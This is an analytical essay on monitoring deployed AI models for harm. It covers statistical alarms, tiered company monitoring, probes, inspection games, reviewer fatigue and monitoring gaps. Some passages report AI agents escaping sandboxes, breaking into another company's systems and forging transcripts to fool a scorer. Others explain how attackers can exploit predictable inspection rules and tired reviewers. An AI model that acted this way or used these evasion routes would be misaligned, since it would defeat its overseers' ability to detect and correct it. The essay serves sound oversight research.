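Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use prediction-powered inference to monitor a model's error rate after release. At each step in their experiments, the monitor receives one labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones, which a second model labels. The monitor computes a lower confidence limit on the average error rate since release, and raises an alarm when this exceeds an upper limit on the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The operator chooses the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm, which was 25% in most of the experiments, and this guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the second model is.

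In one test, a language model answered questions that became harder at step 200, and its average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the labelled items raised one at about step 530. In an image task, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only labelled items raised one at about step 800. A method that used no human labels raised no alarm during the image task.

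Better second models gave earlier alarms. In the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a much smaller model.

The method is slow to detect late changes because it tracks the average error rate since release. If the error rate jumps once and then stays constant, the time at which the average passes the limit is proportional to the time of the jump. If the jump came at step 2,000 instead of 200, the average would not pass the limit until step 2,800, so an alarm would not be justified until 800 steps after the jump.

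The labelled items must also be a random sample of current traffic, so an operator can't use its greedy inspections for this without reweighting them. The second model's judgments help little when harm is rare and most flags are false alarms. The share of the variance they can remove is the squared correlation between the judgments and the truth, which is only 1.5% for the probe in the example with 100,000 sessions. Using the same flags to choose which sessions to inspect, as in the plan with 800 flagged and 200 unflagged sessions, removes about two-thirds of the variance.

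## Do the assumptions hold for real AI traffic?

Real traffic can violate the theorems' assumptions even when the operator knows the harm rates. Accounts may work together, users may react to the monitor, reviewers may tire, a detector's scores may change in meaning, and some traffic may never reach the monitor. Each of these problems invalidates some guarantees but not others.

### How companies monitor their traffic

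AI companies monitor in tiers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for internal traffic that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews interactions, an agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation and, finally, a response by people.

Very little reaches those people. OpenAI's internal coding sessions produced about 1,000 alerts in five months, according to IT Brief UK, which is fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. The automatic tier was not cheap in that case, because OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most capable model at the time, read 99.9% of the traffic. A company can more easily afford this for its own staff's sessions than for a public service.

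Anthropic also monitors its internal traffic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, distinguishes monitoring after the fact from interventions that block an action. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic runs two after-the-fact monitors at sampling rates that depend on the kind of traffic. Claude Opus 4.6 reads every long-reasoning output from common agent software.

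Anthropic has added a first check for misuse by customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation after each response. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment takes little extra computation, only a few more words of output. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't account for harm that both methods miss. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, about 7% of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

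Each assessment includes a priority score for human review. Reviewers who always read the item with the highest score next would be following a greedy rule. But no AI company has publicly said that it chooses inspections using a rule with a proved bound on the optimal policy or an approximation guarantee.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The bans averaged about 63,000 a day. Spending one minute on each would take staff more than 1,000 hours a day, so most bans were probably automatic.

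The number of overturned bans was 10.6% of the number of appeals, up from 3.3% in the previous half-year, when Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. Neither figure is the rate of wrongful bans, because most banned users never appeal. The overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans in early 2026. If the other bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, since users with a good case have more reason to appeal.

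### What cheap detectors catch and cost

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured how much accuracy is lost by using a probe to save compute. They trained a probe on synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes interactions, such as requests for medical advice, that could lead to significant harm. The probe used activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on six other datasets that included medical records, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

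The probe used about a millionth as much computation as the language-model monitors in the same study, because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 43% of the high-stakes interactions, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a language model worked better than using either alone on the same computing budget. They sent the interactions the probe was least sure about to the language model and averaged the two scores. They treated scores closest to the median as the least certain, which suits their test data much better than real traffic. Half of each test set was high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the two classes. If one session in a thousand is harmful, the median session is an ordinary harmless one, and an operator would need a much higher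 cutoff to avoid using the language model on clearly harmless sessions.

The cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues published in November 2026 has only about 350,000 parameters. On 6,282 held-out agent sessions, it detected 93.1% of the harmful passages at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the same passages, detected 72.7%. A language model also labeled the test passages, and the researchers left out those it could not settle, so neither figure includes errors on borderline cases.

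Even a probe uses computing capacity. When this one shared the four GPUs that ran the main model, it reduced output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users and raised the median wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. On a fifth GPU of its own, it reduced output by only 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower.

### Accounts that look harmless one by one

In 2024, Anthropic described a spam network it had found with Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and summarises each group for analysts. The accounts used similar prompts to write text meant to raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation broke the rules, but together the accounts were abusing the service, and Anthropic removed them.

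These accounts were not independent, so the proof that the queue rule is optimal would not cover them. The Whittle index also treats each account separately. The 63% guarantee for finding harm patterns fails too, because it holds only when inspection results are independent.

The network also violates a more basic assumption, that harm is a property of an account. A perfect reviewer who reads one of the conversations will correctly judge it benign, because the abuse is visible only across several. In the extreme case, each inspection has no value on its own, like the login record without the payment record, and even the guarantee based on the adaptive submodularity ratio falls to zero.

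The bound from Blackwell dominance still holds, because its hidden state can describe all the accounts at once, including who controls them. It can show that skipping an inspection would be a mistake, but not which account to inspect.

An operator can recover some of the other guarantees by treating each group of similar accounts as a single item. A reviewer who sees the whole group can notice the coordination, and separate groups may be close to independent. Grouping by text would miss a network that gives each account a different part of a task. The operator could instead group accounts by the people responsible. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) does this in its case studies, where it labels each actor that abuses the company's models.

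### Bans, retrained models and users who adapt

As earlier examples showed, bans violate an assumption of both the Blackwell bound and the queue rule, but the two-sided bounds and the Whittle index can allow for them.

The AI model changes as well. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that flagged outputs can lead the company to adjust the model's training or its standing instructions. Harm may then become rarer or take another form, so old estimates of how often accounts turn harmful may be wrong. The theorems can still apply between updates if the operator re-estimates the rates after each one.

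Users who react to the monitor are a harder problem, because their behaviour depends on the inspection rule. Most detector tests do not measure this reaction. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attempts succeeded, and with it, 0.56% succeeded without raising a flag. But Shade had made these attacks without feedback from the probe, so it could not learn to avoid it. Even so, for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test, at least one successful attack went unflagged. An attacker who found these attacks could repeat them.

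AI agents may adapt too. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an evaluation group that investigated the incident, found that the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and researched ways to fake, edit or delete them (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. The theorems assume fixed probabilities for what an inspection shows in each hidden state, but an agent that edits its transcript changes those probabilities.

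### Why a predictable rule invites evasion

Game theorists study this kind of conflict as an inspection game, in which an inspector chooses where to look and an opponent chooses where to break the rules.

Suppose an attacker can use either an agent session, where an attack does 10 units of harm, or a chat, where it does 6. The monitor can inspect only one of the two in each period, and an inspection stops any attack there.

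| Monitor's rule | Expected harm, attack in agent session | Expected harm, attack in chat | Expected harm if the attacker knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inspect the agent session | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Always inspect the chat | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Inspect the agent session with probability 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

If the monitor inspects the agent session with probability $x$, the expected harm is $10(1-x)$ from an attack on the session and $6x$ from an attack in the chat. These are equal at $x=0.625$. At that value, the attacker gains nothing from knowing the probabilities, as long as each period's choice stays secret.

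A greedy rule inspects wherever expected harm is highest. It starts with the agent session, so the attacker moves to the chat. Inspection then shifts to the chat, and the attacker moves back. An attacker who can predict every inspection does at least 6 units of harm per period, 60% more than under the random rule.

Inspections can also deter attacks. If a successful attack is worth $g$ to the attacker and getting caught costs $L$, an attack does not pay when the chance of an inspection is at least

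$$\frac{g}{g+L}.$$

If the loss $L$ from getting caught is four times the gain $g$ from a success, inspecting 20% of sessions is enough to deter misuse. If a banned user can open a new account with almost no effort or expense, so that $L$ is only a tenth of $g$, the monitor would have to inspect 91%. Bans therefore deter little unless accounts are hard to replace.

A greedy rule that counts only the harm it finds leaves out deterrence. If inspecting 20% of agent sessions deters all attacks in that traffic, the inspections find nothing, so the rule moves them elsewhere and the attacks return.

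None of the POMDP theorems covers users like these, because they all assume that how accounts change does not depend on the monitor's rule. In the example, the random rule instead guarantees an expected harm of at most 3.75, whatever the attacker does. The monitor needs to know how much harm each kind of attack can do, but it does not need a belief about where the next attack will come.

The worst-case guarantee for DE-CuSum also partly holds. If the score has a floor, the guarantee covers an attacker who chooses the worst moment to start attacking, but not one who learns to produce harmless-looking readings. An operator that already inspects a random share of traffic to estimate harm rates also gets some protection from those inspections, because attackers cannot predict which interactions will be inspected.

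### Reviewers who tire

In most of the theorems, a given type of inspection has the same error rates every time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when reviewers get tired. In this model, an AI coding agent proposes actions, and an automatic guard either allows each one or sends it to a person. The person's chance of judging the $\ell$-th action correctly is

$$r(\ell)=\max\{0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\ell-C)\},$$

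where $C$ is the number of actions the reviewer can handle before getting tired. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is always right up to the 25th action, right 50% of the time at the 50th, and right 20% of the time from the 65th onward.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, mostly difficult cases, with a language model scoring the ambiguous ones for risk.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
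|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, sending every action to the reviewer lets more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them. This pattern follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. A study of real reviewers could find a different best share or show that fatigue matters less.

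An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. If the reviewer's capacity is 25 and the guard sends it 88% of routine actions, the attack has a 40% chance of success after 50 routine actions. If the guard sends 26%, the chance stays at zero until there are about 100 routine actions.

The proof of the Blackwell bound fails when reviewers tire, because each inspection makes later ones worse. Skipping an inspection keeps the reviewer fresh, which may be worth more than the information the inspection would provide. The 63% guarantee has the same problem, since an item's value depends on when the reviewer reads it. Limiting each reviewer to $C$ items turns fatigue into a hard cap. Review quality is constant below the cap, so the 63% guarantee can apply. But as the two-account example showed, a policy bound proved for a price per inspection may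 not hold under a cap.

The order of reading also matters. Turan's reviewer takes actions as they arrive, so routine ones can use up attention before a dangerous one appears. A reviewer of stored sessions can sort them first. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reads 100 sessions, where 25 suspicious sessions each have a 20% chance of being harmful and the other 75 each have a 1% chance. Reading the suspicious sessions first finds 5.3 harmful sessions on average, reading in random order finds 3.2, and reading the suspicious ones last finds 1.5.

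The greedy order is optimal here when all harmful sessions count equally and the result of reading one session doesn't change beliefs about the others. The reviewer's accuracy never rises with the number of sessions read, so the reviewer should read the most suspicious ones first, while still fresh.

Reviewers can also disagree when they aren't tired. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. People might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but an operator with several reviewers should not assume they all have the same error rate.

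### Scores that change in meaning

A monitor's beliefs are wrong if its detector's error rates change with the traffic and the monitor keeps using the old ones.

Operators can give an alarm a proved false-alarm rate under one condition. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this by calibrating the threshold on labelled data. The operator collects $n$ safe sessions and chooses the most sensitive threshold at which the number of false alarms $k$ among them satisfies

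$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

The false-alarm rate on new safe sessions is then at most $\varepsilon$, on average over possible calibration samples. With 999 safe sessions and a limit of 1%, the threshold may produce up to nine false alarms.

This guarantee covers errors, not how close the monitor comes to the optimal policy. It doesn't ensure that the monitor catches any harm, and even a detector that scored sessions at random could meet it. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, the monitor caught close to 100% of harmful outputs on one dataset and less than 80% on another. They also describe a version that limits missed harm, but it requires labelled examples of harmful sessions.

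The calibration sessions must come from the same distribution as the deployment traffic. In Alfano and colleagues' results, the threshold that flagged 0.56% of benign coding sessions flagged 5.73% of benign cybersecurity requests, which suggests how much the false positive rate can rise when the distributions differ.

Suppose one item in a thousand is harmful in both coding and cybersecurity traffic, and the probe catches 78.7% of harmful items in both, the rate measured for cybersecurity requests. A flagged coding session then has a 12% chance of being harmful, and a flagged cybersecurity request has a 1.4% chance. A monitor that used one false-alarm rate for both would treat them as equally suspicious, so every inspection it chose might have only a ninth of the best available gain, which would lower the guarantee from 63% to about 10%.

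Rankings within one kind of traffic are more robust. If a higher score still means a higher chance of harm, a greedy rule that picks the most suspicious item makes the same choice even when all its probabilities are wrong. The same is true of the queue rule, which uses only the initial order and the verdicts. But wrong probabilities can change what a rule inspects if it acts whenever the belief passes a fixed threshold.

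An operator can calibrate the detector separately for each kind of traffic, which may not take much data. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe by adding 32 labelled examples from the intended setting to its training data. Attackers make it harder to keep any calibration up to date. After studying 832 banned accounts, Anthropic concluded that older ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones work less well because AI can now link many parts of an attack.

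### Traffic that no detector sees

The guarantees cover only traffic that the monitor can choose to inspect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a large gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between Anthropic's models and the contractors who gave feedback on them. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nothing from this traffic reached a reviewer.

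Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and 30 random transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is good evidence about the flagged transcripts but weaker evidence about the others, because the random transcripts also came from the flagged group. To estimate what Sonnet 5 missed, staff would have had to read a random sample of unflagged exchanges. Even if they had read 3,000 and found no harm, they could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful exchanges was below one in a thousand, which would still allow up to 133,000 of them.

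OpenAI's current monitor of agents' written reasoning wasn't running on the agents involved in the July break-in. The company's report, which Henry quotes, says the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Even a small gap in monitoring can contain much of the harm. OpenAI has said that the unmonitored 0.1% of its internal coding traffic comes mainly from custom or local setups. If half the sessions in a gap of this size were harmful, compared with one in a thousand monitored sessions, the gap would contain a third of all harmful sessions.

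Policy bounds remain valid within the monitored traffic. If its other conditions hold, the 63% guarantee does too, but it applies to what the best policy could find in that traffic, not to all the harm on the service. Inverse-probability weighting fails for the whole service because unmonitored sessions have no chance of inspection. Operators have to look for gaps in other ways, such as comparing the monitor's logs with billing or computing records that cover every use of the model.
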